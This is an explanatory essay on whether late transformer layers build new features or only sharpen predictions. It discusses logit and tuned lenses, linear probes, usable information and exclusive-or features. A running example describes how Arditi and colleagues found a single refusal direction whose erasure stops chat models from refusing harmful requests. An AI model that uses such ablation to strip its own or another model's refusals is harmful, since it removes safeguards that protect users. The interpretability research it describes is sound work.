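# Do late transformer layers add new features, or only sharpen predictions already made?

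## What counts as adding a feature, and what as only sharpening a prediction?

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Nearly every such model today is a transformer, a network that passes the text through a stack of similar layers and computes its prediction from the last layer's output. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Researchers disagree about what the late layers contribute, where "late" means the second half of the stack unless a study uses its own range. According to the composition account, late layers combine earlier results into new features, while according to the refinement account, they only adjust a prediction that earlier layers have already formed. The answer matters to engineers who want to remove layers from a model and to safety researchers who want to detect harmful requests from a model's internal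 state.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) asked whether successive layers of an image-recognition network repeat much the same operation, refining the representation a little each time, or change the representation more fundamentally. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) asks a similar question about language models: do deeper models compose features into computations that a shallow model cannot perform, or do they spread the same kinds of computation over more layers? Both papers consider two possible answers, but a late layer can do at least four things, and two of them fit neither answer well.

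### From text to prediction

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and this vector is the starting state at that token's position. Every layer then changes the state by addition:

h(l+1) = h(l) + write(l)

The running vector h is called the residual stream, and h(l) is its state as it enters layer l. A layer's write is the vector it adds to the stream. Because layers only add, a later layer can cancel an earlier result by writing its negative, but cannot overwrite it.

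A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their linearly transformed states. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the models that Csordás and colleagues analysed, attention acts first and the MLP acts on the updated stream, so the whole layer's write is the sum of the two outputs, which equals h(l+1) − h(l).

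After the last layer comes the output head. It normalises the final state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which yields one number, a logit, for every token. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Adding the same constant to all logits does not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Entropy, defined as −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) and measured in bits, is a standard measure of how spread out the distribution is. A distribution that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has an entropy of 15.6 bits, and one that puts all the probability on a single token has an entropy of zero.

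### Features, probes and the refusal example

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model represents and that an observer can read from its activations, the vectors it computes during a run. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that many features correspond to directions, so the further an activation lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the property is present.

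Researchers usually look for such properties with a linear probe. Alain and Bengio took the activations h at one layer and, without changing the network, trained a separate classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to predict a label from them. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the label is linearly readable at that layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier whose layers also add to a running total, probe error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the sixteenth.

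Refusal makes a good running example. Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched 13 open chat models for a direction behind that behaviour. Their method needs only averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the positions of the template tokens that stand between the user's words and the reply. For each layer l and position i they then computed

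r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful prompts − mean of h(l, i) over harmless prompts

Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever they have in common. For example, (3, 1) minus (1, 1) is (2, 0), so the shared second coordinate drops out. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 prompts of each sort. They kept the one that did best at preventing refusals when erased from the stream and causing them when added, while leaving the model's behavior otherwise much the same.

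The subtraction in this recipe cannot separate harmfulness from refusal when the two nearly always occur together, as they do in a well-trained chat model, which refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In the three models tested, the states at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the template that follows the instruction, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. The paper therefore takes a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one.

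The phrase "the refusal direction" simplifies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. The examples below concern only refusals of harmful requests.

### Four things a write can do

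One possible effect of a late layer is that a new property becomes linearly readable. For example, a linear probe might be able to tell whether a request was harmful after the layer, when no linear probe could before it. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes an unusually clear case in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. These models learn in stages, starting from purely local statistics. When the number of layers matched the depth of the grammar, the best prediction for stage k was linearly decodable after layer k.

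A layer may also translate a property that the state already represents into output tokens. The output head responds only to what lies along its own rows, so a trained probe may find harmfulness along a direction that hardly affects the logits. If a layer then writes towards the tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", it moves an existing result to where the head can use it, without establishing anything further about the request. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) divides a model's depth into four stages and assigns the third largely to this work.

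Re-ranking is a change in the order of candidates that were already readable, such as when a layer moves "Sorry" ahead of "Sure". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports what looks like re-ranking on a large scale. Early layers push frequent tokens to the top, and later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context. How much of this is strictly re-ranking depends on which tokens count as candidates. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so one has to choose a cutoff, such as the top five.

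Finally, the layer may rescale the distribution, making it sharper or flatter without changing the order of the tokens. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) observed flattening on a task about family relations, where the entropy of the prediction fell and then rose again in the final layers.

Translation and re-ranking don't fit clearly under either adding features or sharpening predictions. A researcher who studies how the state affects the logits would see translation as adding something new, while one who probes the state for facts about the prompt would not. Re-ranking is usually classed as refinement because it adjusts an existing distribution. But when the two candidates are "Sure" and "Sorry", re-ranking decides whether the user gets an answer, so it seems a mistake to group it with changes that only make the model more confident in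 the same prediction.

### A rescaling and an exclusive-or

Two candidate tokens with logits 1 and 0 have softmax probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. If a layer then triples both logits, to 3 and 0, the probabilities become about 0.95 and 0.05 and the entropy drops to 0.28 bits, but the same token remains the most likely. A user could have produced the same distribution without the layer by dividing the original logits by a temperature of one third before the softmax. If the model always outputs its top token, as in the refusal experiments of Arditi and colleagues, a pure rescaling at every step doesn't change the output.

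Researchers often measure how much a layer changes the prediction by the KL divergence, Σ p(i) log₂ (p(i)/q(i)), which is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. It does not distinguish rescaling from re-ranking. The divergence from the tripled distribution to the original one is about 0.25 bits, even though both have the same top candidate. Swapping two nearly tied candidates, from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52, changes the top candidate but gives a divergence of only about 0.005 bits. A late layer with a small effect on this measure may therefore still have changed which candidate ranks first.

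A write can instead create a feature, such as whether a simple sentence is true. This depends on whether the claim is true once any "not" is removed (call this a) and whether the sentence contains a "not" (call this b). "Paris is not the capital of Italy" is true because a is 0 and b is 1. In general, the sentence is true when exactly one of a and b holds, which is their exclusive-or.

Let the residual stream hold a along one direction and b along another, each with the value 0 or 1. A linear probe multiplies them by weights u and v, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold c. To single out the true sentences it would need

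0 < c,  u > c,  v > c,  and  u + v < c

Adding the second and third conditions gives u + v > 2c. Since c is positive, u + v is also greater than c, which contradicts the fourth condition. Reversing all the signs fails in the same way. So truth is not linearly readable, even though everything that determines it is. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

An MLP needs two hidden units to repair this. The expression

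max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one property holds and 0 otherwise. If the layer writes this value along a third direction, a probe that looks only along that direction separates true sentences from false ones without error. For "both" or "at least one" the layer would have had nothing to do, because a suitable threshold on a + b already picks out either.

Writing the exclusive-or along the third direction may leave the predicted distribution unchanged, if the output head does not respond to that direction and only a later layer uses it. Rescaling, by contrast, changes the distribution without making any further property of the sentence readable. A study that tracks only the prediction from layer to layer can therefore miss new features.

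### Why the angle of a write does not settle the matter

A possible alternative to using probes is to classify writes by their geometry. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's write and the stream it is added to. They interpret zero as a new feature, a negative value as erasure, and a positive value as strengthening a feature already present. *Tapered Language Models* (2026) applied the same reasoning to MLPs, found that their outputs align more with the stream as depth increases, and concluded that later MLPs reinforce existing content rather than compute new features.

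That conclusion is too strong for the measurement. Suppose the stream is 10 units long in one direction, and a layer writes 3 units in that direction and 1 unit in a direction no earlier layer has used. The cosine between the layer's output and the stream is 0.95, which looks like almost pure reinforcement, but the 1 unit in the new direction may carry the exclusive-or. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that new features do not show up in the cosine when a layer mixes them with strengthening or erasing. They add that models probably pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions. Features would then overlap, which would also make the simple reading of angles doubtful.

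Similarity between the states themselves is an even weaker guide. Each state contains the sum of all earlier writes, so neighbouring states resemble each other by construction. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) quantify this in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They condense the similarities between a model's L layers into one number, which would be L if the states were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. Even when the writes are all unrelated to each other, the number is only 2L/(L+1), or 1.94 for a model of 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured fell below this value. They attribute the shortfall largely to correlation between the writes, and warn against taking it as evidence that models leave their depth unused.

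### Why "new" cannot mean new information

The exclusive-or example is puzzling because the layer that wrote the truth value computed it from only a and b, so the answer was, in the ordinary sense of "information", already present before that layer.

In any transformer, once the prompt is fixed, the states at all positions in one layer determine everything the later layers compute, since they are a fixed function of those states. A probe powerful enough to imitate the remaining layers could therefore read the model's final prediction from a middle layer, or from the embeddings before the first layer has run. Alain and Bengio made this point with the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot have more mutual information with X than Y has. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. Pimentel, Valvoda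 and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to BERT, an earlier language model, and concluded that its internal vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

Later layers also preserve the information in the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard conditions two different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token, and that training preserves this. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a single layer's states at all positions. It works through the positions in order, trying vocabulary entries at each one until the state matches. So a layer neither adds information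 about the prompt nor, in practice, loses any, and the remaining difficulty is extracting it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same inverse problem, also describes the right answer as unique but hard to compute efficiently.

The argument applies only to the states at all positions taken together. A single position does gain information, because attention brings it from other positions. Suppose the harmfulness of a request is readable at the end of the user's instruction in one layer, and at the end of the template three layers later. A probe trained only at the template will make harmfulness look like a new feature, when attention may just have copied it. A property should count as new only if no linear probe could read it at any position in an earlier layer.

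### Information for a limited reader

If the amount of information cannot rise with depth but something still improves, the improvement must be in how easily a reader can extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, a reader could learn as much from the ciphertext as from the plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with whatever the reader wants to know. A real reader, with limited computing power, can learn far more from the plain text, so decryption is useful even though it adds no information.

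The definition fixes in advance a set V of permitted readers. A reader f takes an observation x and returns a probability for each possible value y of the unknown quantity Y. Readers in V must also be free to ignore the observation. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average value of −log₂ f[x](y) that any reader f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no observation) − H_V(Y | X)

The second line defines predictive V-information, or usable information, as how much better the best reader in the permitted set V predicts Y when it has X. This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible reader. When V is smaller, computation can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

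In the exclusive-or example, suppose all four combinations of a and b are equally likely and V contains only linear probes with a softmax. Before the write, the best probe assigns a probability of one half to "true" in every case, so the usable information is 0 bits. After the write, it is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the write.

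Usable information can also measure how much a single layer contributes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which is the information about Y that a reader can use in one variable beyond what it can use in another. If the first variable is the state after a layer and the second is the state before it, this measures how much more readable the layer has made Y. The same measure covers translation, where usable information stays level for trained linear probes but rises for the model's own output head.

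All this depends on the choice of V, which is open to dispute. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, since a weak one underestimates what the representation contains. That is right for measuring content, but it doesn't work for measuring progress through a network, because a strong enough probe finds everything in the lowest layers. They come close to this problem when they call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction". One good reason to favour linear probes is that the output head is linear apart from a normalisation step, and so are the matrices through which attention and the MLP read the stream. The next component can therefore directly pick up any property that a linear probe can read. Restricting V to linear probes is still a convention, though, because an MLP can work with a and b even if no earlier layer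 has computed their exclusive-or.

Readability alone is also not enough, because a property can become easier to read by accident. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Although the weights were random, the probes' error dropped from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer. Random nonlinear mixing has this effect on many properties, and some will become easier to read by accident in a trained model too. A feature therefore counts as new at a layer only if it becomes linearly readable there, was not linearly readable before, and the model uses it. Only an intervention can establish that the model uses it. The standard intervention replaces each state h with h − (r · h) r, where r is a direction of length 1. This removes the component along r and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model's behaviour does not change, the probe has probably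 found a by-product.

### Three accounts and what they predict

Composition requires layers that depend on one another, and Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define such dependence exactly. Let g(i) be the function that computes an earlier layer's write and g(j) the function for a later one. The dependence of the later layer on the earlier is

g(j)(h + g(i)(h)) − g(j)(h)

or in words, what the later layer writes when the earlier one has acted, minus what it would have written otherwise. If this is zero for all pairs and larger groups, each layer edits the stream independently and nothing builds on anything. The converse does not follow. A late layer whose only function is to double the lead of whichever token is ahead depends heavily on earlier layers, and it only rescales. Dependence is necessary for the composition account and falls short of proving it.

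*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the refinement account from each other and from composition. In the first, layers take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer, and more layers make the steps finer. In the second, each layer makes a similar contribution with its own errors, which partly cancel when the contributions are summed. In both versions, an additional layer improves accuracy but adds no new kind of result. Under composition, simple inputs should be finished early, while complex ones keep changing in later layers. Liu and colleagues hold that no single regime fully describes real models.

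A third view is that layers at different depths do different work. In the version described in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, a model first assembles words from tokens, then builds features, then converts these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the distribution. Unlike the other two accounts, this one treats converting features into predictions as a separate stage. It is less specific on other points, notably on what should change when a problem is harder.

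The table lists what we should expect if each account, in its simplest form, is true. A "feature dictionary" is the large collection of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few of those directions.

| Evidence | Composition account | Refinement account | Depth works in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts at each layer | Some properties, and answers that depend on them, become readable only in late layers | The eventual answer leads by about mid-depth; afterwards mainly its probability changes | Probes improve first, candidate tokens appear later, sharpening comes last |
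| Removing a late layer | Later writes change, because they used the missing result | Later writes stay nearly the same and the loss is small | The damage depends on the stage to which the layer belongs |
| Hard problems | Answers appear deeper in the stack, and later steps of the solution in later layers | Easy and hard problems use the same depth | No firm prediction; feature building might last longer |
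| Feature dictionaries | Late dictionaries contain properties of the input with no earlier counterpart | Late dictionaries match those of middle layers, with different strengths | Late dictionaries contain mostly features tied to output tokens |
| Safety directions | For some requests, harm or refusal becomes readable only after a late combination of earlier features | Harm and refusal are both readable by mid-depth; the directions stay put and only their strength changes | Harm is readable by mid-depth, and later layers turn it into the wording of a refusal |

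## Does the prediction readable at each layer only grow more certain?

Much of the case for the refinement account goes back to a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), whose author writes under the name nostalgebraist. The post examines the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and treats the state at each depth as if it were the final one. The model's actual logits at a position are

W · Norm(h(l) + write(l) + write(l+1) + … + write(L))

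where L is the last layer, Norm is the normalisation in the output head, and W is the head's matrix. The logit lens, as nostalgebraist called the method, leaves out the remaining writes:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W · Norm(h(l))

A softmax turns the result into probabilities, so every layer yields a next-token prediction of its own.

On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. The middle layers usually gave a "pretty good guess", and the token that the model finally ranked first was in most cases already near the top, though not always at the top. The later layers seemed to be "refining these guesses in light of one another". After "GPT-3, an aut", one of the earlier guesses was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". So later layers sometimes changed the leading token as well as its probability, even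 in the passage that suggested the refinement account.

Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why predictions can be read from intermediate layers. A layer that adds nothing leaves the state unchanged, so a representation that the output head can decode tends to persist from layer to layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favors many small changes over one large one. If a change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, ten changes of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of only 0.1. A smooth approach to the final prediction may therefore be partly due to this penalty, whatever the layers are computing.

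The same post contains an example that fits the refinement account badly. The text contrasts two meanings of "plasma" and repeats the phrase "when people say", so the next word should be "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicts this correctly, but the word ranks low until the very last layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurs, the word stays unusually readable through the layers, which suggests that attention copied it from there. If so, the word's identity was already represented before the late layers. The logit lens cannot show whether any earlier state also represented that "plasma" comes next, because it detects only what already lies along the rows of the output head.

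### When the output head does not fit a middle layer

Other models gave much less consistent results. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often returned the input token itself in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. When they averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over many texts, the averages diverged from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, despite their very different sizes.

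Models also don't always discard the input token almost at once and work in terms of predictions from then on, as nostalgebraist concluded GPT-2 does. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. Early states decoded to the current token, middle states often to nothing meaningful, and late states to the next token. At the word "musical" in an article on the Fourier transform, the lens returned "musical" up to layer 20 and then switched to "instrument". On average, the switch came around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar transition at other depths.

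An unreadable middle layer has two possible explanations. The model may not have formed a prediction yet, or it may have formed one in a code that the output head does not read. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to allow for the second possibility. It applies a learned correction to the state before the logit lens:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) stands in for the average of the later layers' writes, which the logit lens wrongly sets to zero. The matrix A(l) allows for features that lie along different directions at different depths. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a separate A(l) and b(l) for each layer to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. Because the target is the model's own output, even when that output is wrong, training does not reward the lens for learning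 the correct answer independently.

The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens, and its predictions usually approached that output smoothly. A correction trained for one layer also worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so the model's internal representation seems to change gradually. Belrose and colleagues call this iterative inference, in which each layer incrementally updates a hidden prediction of the next token.

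The two lenses measure different things. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens to measure how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what the state would become after further processing. Comparing the two lenses could identify the translation described earlier. If the tuned lens already gives the final prediction at some layer and the logit lens does not, the layers above may only be turning an existing result into output tokens. If the tuned lens's prediction also improves over those later layers, they are making something easier to read.

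A trained lens might still rely on cues that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in Pythia 410M by finding the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of 24, then removing the same directions from the running model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. However, directions that barely influenced the lens still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This effect is small, but it is relevant to the composition account because it suggests that the last layers use some information in the state that is not yet part of any readable prediction.

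Late layers can also make an answer worse. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the prompt contains several worked examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Sharpening alone cannot cause this drop, so layers after the peak must have moved other answers ahead, presumably as the misleading examples took effect.

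### A divergence that has to reach zero

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B, using their standard sample of ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. From about the middle of the stack, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final one falls, while the overlap between the two predictions' five most likely tokens rises sharply. Csordás and colleagues take both trends as evidence that the second half of the model mainly refines the output distribution rather than performing a new kind of computation.

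The fall in divergence doesn't establish that late layers only sharpen a prediction. After the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the output head, so the divergence is zero whether the late layers only rescaled the prediction or worked out the answer from scratch. Since the divergence starts high, it has to fall somewhere, and a layer that computed a new feature and wrote the corresponding answer towards the output would also lower it. We also can't tell from the size of the divergence at a given layer whether the remaining layers will rescale the prediction or re-rank the candidate tokens.

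The overlap curve is more informative, and it is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the refinement account. New tokens keep entering the top five after mid-depth, but if the second half of the layers only rescaled the prediction, the top five at mid-depth would already match the final five. The new tokens may already have been represented in a form the output head could not read, in which case the late layers are translating. They may also have risen through re-ranking, or because a late layer computed something new. The tuned lens could help distinguish these explanations, since its prediction should hardly change after mid-depth if the late layers only translate.

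The two curves show roughly where in Llama 3.1 70B the output head begins to produce the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues also ran layer-skipping experiments, which give more direct evidence on whether late layers use one another's results.

### Frequent tokens first

Tracking which token ranks first at each layer is a better test of the refinement account. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* does this with the tuned lens in four models, including the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B. The paper sorts tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent make up about a quarter of that text and about a third of Pythia's final predictions, but more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer. About 80% of those guesses no longer rank first at the final layer, and the same is true of nearly all first-layer guesses outside the thousand most frequent tokens.

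The paper calls this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". A difficulty with this description is that a lens trained to match the output would produce frequent guesses even if the model had made no guess at all. Imagine a state from which the lens can read nothing. Its best policy is to give one fixed distribution q for every prompt. The part of the average KL divergence that depends on q is

−Σ m(i) log₂ q(i)

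where m(i) is the average probability that the model's final output gives to token i. This sum is smallest when q equals m. The lens would then return the average output every time, and its top guess would always be the same very common token. That guess would also be wrong for most prompts. A high share of frequent tokens and a high rate of overturned guesses are therefore just what one should expect from a lens that has little to go on.

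"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tries to rule out this problem by comparing each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final output. The two agree, but the imaginary lens that reads nothing would also pass this test perfectly, because it always outputs the average. The paper also notes that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, although the training objective is the same at every layer. The problem would produce this pattern too, since the lens has more to read in later layers and need not fall back on the average.

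Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They cut the contribution of the token "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, making it comparable to that of much rarer tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. Something in the early states therefore probably does favour it, although the experiment adjusted only one token. The logit lens results don't support this, since the lens's top guesses in the early layers come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. They attribute this to the lens's failure to decode those layers and to the large number of rare tokens.

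Early states seem to contain little information about the next token beyond what is common in the language. The apparent guess may come from the lens rather than the model. A first-layer guess that is gone by the last layer could also have disappeared anywhere in between, so the 80% figure doesn't show what the late layers in particular do.

The layer at which the model's eventual output token first becomes the top prediction is more relevant. Under the simplest refinement account, this would happen at about mid-depth, or layer 16 of 32. Determiners such as "the" become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, partly because the lens's early guesses are so often determiners. Nouns, verbs and adjectives do so close to layer 20. For factual questions that the models answer correctly in a single token, the average is about layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in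 Llama. When the answer has several tokens, the first becomes the top prediction at about layer 25 in both models.

These are averages of the first time a token leads, and it may later lose the lead. The last time a token crossed each rank threshold followed a similar pattern. So for many content words, the late layers still settle which token comes first, which is at least re-ranking. A lens aimed only at output tokens cannot show whether this re-ranking depends on new features.

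### Choosing among A, B, C and D

Tasks with a fixed set of answers make it easier to distinguish finding the valid answers from choosing among them, two steps that run together in ordinary text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gave the models four solved examples, followed by either a multiple-choice exam question from MMLU, with options A to D, or a sentence to classify as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers and stayed there in the second half while their order changed. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's leading option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, the model favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

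An activation patching experiment checked this by copying a state from one run of the model into another. It took the state at the answer position while the model classified a sentence's sentiment, and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model answered an MMLU question. After a patch in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the answer letters. After a patch beyond the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative". The experiment does not rely on a lens, and in three of the four models the change came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama3-8B the lens placed the transition too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top candidates.

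The patch confirms that the kind of answer is fixed at the answer position by roughly the middle of the stack. It does not show when the model chooses between the options, because the two tasks have no options in common. Testing that would require patching between two MMLU questions with different correct letters and finding the layer from which the copied state makes the model output the source question's letter. Without that test, the claim that the choice comes later rests on the lens results.

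Some of the late switching may also be between options that Pythia-6.9B scores almost equally because it cannot answer the question. The model is weak on exam questions. Belrose and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 32% for even the larger Pythia 12B on ARC-Challenge, a science test whose questions mostly have four options.

If the late layers do choose among the four answer letters, the usual measures would make that choice look like a small refinement, even though all the model's knowledge of the subject enters at that step. Narrowing 50,000 equally likely tokens to four reduces the entropy from 15.6 bits to 2, and picking one of the four removes only the last 2 bits. Before that pick, the prediction reflects only the format of the question, and accuracy would be 25%, the same as guessing. The pick can be called an adjustment to an existing prediction, because the four letters were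 already leading. But that description makes the refinement account almost impossible to refute, since any answer can count as an adjustment to a list of possible answers.

The composition account isn't established either. An earlier layer may already represent which option is correct, at that option's position or in a code unrelated to the letters, and later layers may only attach the letter. A researcher could test this by training linear probes for the correct option at every position in every layer. If the probes succeed only where the choice appears, and the model uses the information they find, the late layers have added a feature. If the probes succeed well before that, the late layers have translated an existing feature into a letter.

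### Distributions that flatten near the end

In several experiments, entropy does not fall all the way to the output, as it should if late layers only made the model more certain. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, prompted models with sentences such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and used the logit lens to track the country and its capital through the layers. In GPT-2 small, the country became noticeable in the tenth of the 12 layers, and the capital overtook it in the eleventh. The probabilities of both then dropped sharply close to the output.

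The logit lens does not reveal the vector that moves "Paris" ahead of "France". The eleventh layer's MLP adds this vector to the residual stream. It is nearly perpendicular to the output rows of both tokens, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.03, and neither word appeared when Lv and colleagues decoded it by itself. This late re-ranking changes the content of the prediction, since "France" and "Paris" are not two versions of the same answer. However, the model may first retrieve the capital earlier, because one attention head in the previous layer already maps some countries to their capitals.

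Lv and colleagues attribute the drop at the end to two sources. Most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first position of the text and copy information from it that favors frequent tokens such as "and" or "a". The last MLP then moves the state away from the answer and towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. When Lv and colleagues blocked the attention to the first position and subtracted the MLP's contribution, the probability of the correct capital in GPT-2 small rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They call this an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism and report it in models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The drop was smaller when the prompt contained solved examples. They say earlier work missed the decline because it tracked only the answer's rank.

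Lower confidence can be an improvement for a model trained to predict text. Its loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model gives 0.95 to one of two possible tokens, but that token is right only 60% of the time, its average loss is 1.77 bits. A final layer that lowers the 0.95 to 0.60 reduces the loss to 0.97 bits without changing the leading token. In the capitals task, "the capital of France is" can also continue in many ways, and Lv and colleagues found that without examples GPT-2 tends towards safe words such as "not". A low probability for "Paris" might therefore be a reasonable forecast of the text. The mechanism also does more than rescale probabilities, because a push towards particular frequent tokens can move them above the answer.

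Curth and colleagues found the same tendency in a broader set of models, from GPT-2 to 14-billion-parameter versions of Phi. They used stories that describe a chain of family relations and stop just before the answer. For example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and therefore Elizabeth is Michael's … The answer is always one of 14 family words, each a single token, so the prediction can be studied at one position. In every model, the logit lens gave these words very high probability at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Over the layers where the lens gave readable predictions, entropy fell and then rose late, as already mentioned. In almost all the models, the total probability of the family words also dipped at the end.

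In Phi-4-Reasoning, the decline led to wrong answers. On the hardest stories, which require ten steps, accuracy measured with the lens reached up to 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the last. The top token at the end was often a blank made of underscores. Late layers appear to undo a result here, but Curth and colleagues suggest that the input format may account for part of the drop. Developers had trained this model to expect a particular format, and Curth and colleagues gave it the bare story. An unfinished sentence of this kind looks rather like a worksheet exercise, so a blank is a plausible continuation. Running the same stories in the expected format would show how much of the drop remains.

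The format problem cannot explain the general pattern, because GPT-2 and Pythia never went through such training and need no special format. More generally, the logit lens may misjudge confidence in middle layers, since the output head was trained only on final states. If the lens makes those layers look too certain, part of the rise in entropy is an artefact. The experiment by Lv and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because they changed the last layer and measured the effect on the model's real output.

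A late rise in entropy counts against steady sharpening, and against the version of the stages view in which sharpening comes last. It is still consistent with the refinement account, because lowering confidence also adjusts an existing prediction. Curth and colleagues think the final layers may be restructuring the distribution to improve calibration, which would mean matching the model's confidence to how often it is right. Cases where the leading token changes late, as it does from the country to the capital, do count against the refinement account.

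Even the direction of the entropy change may depend on the model and the text. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) proposes a way of sampling from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Standard sampling draws the next token from the last layer's distribution alone. The proposed method also applies the output head to several layers just below the last, to use the entropy preserved there. This makes sense only if those layers still give probability to alternatives that the final layer suppresses, which would mean that the final layer sharpens the prediction. The conflict with the family stories may be only apparent, since continuing a chain of reasoning is a different task from completing a bare sentence with a single word.

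## How can a layer change the model's confidence and nothing else?

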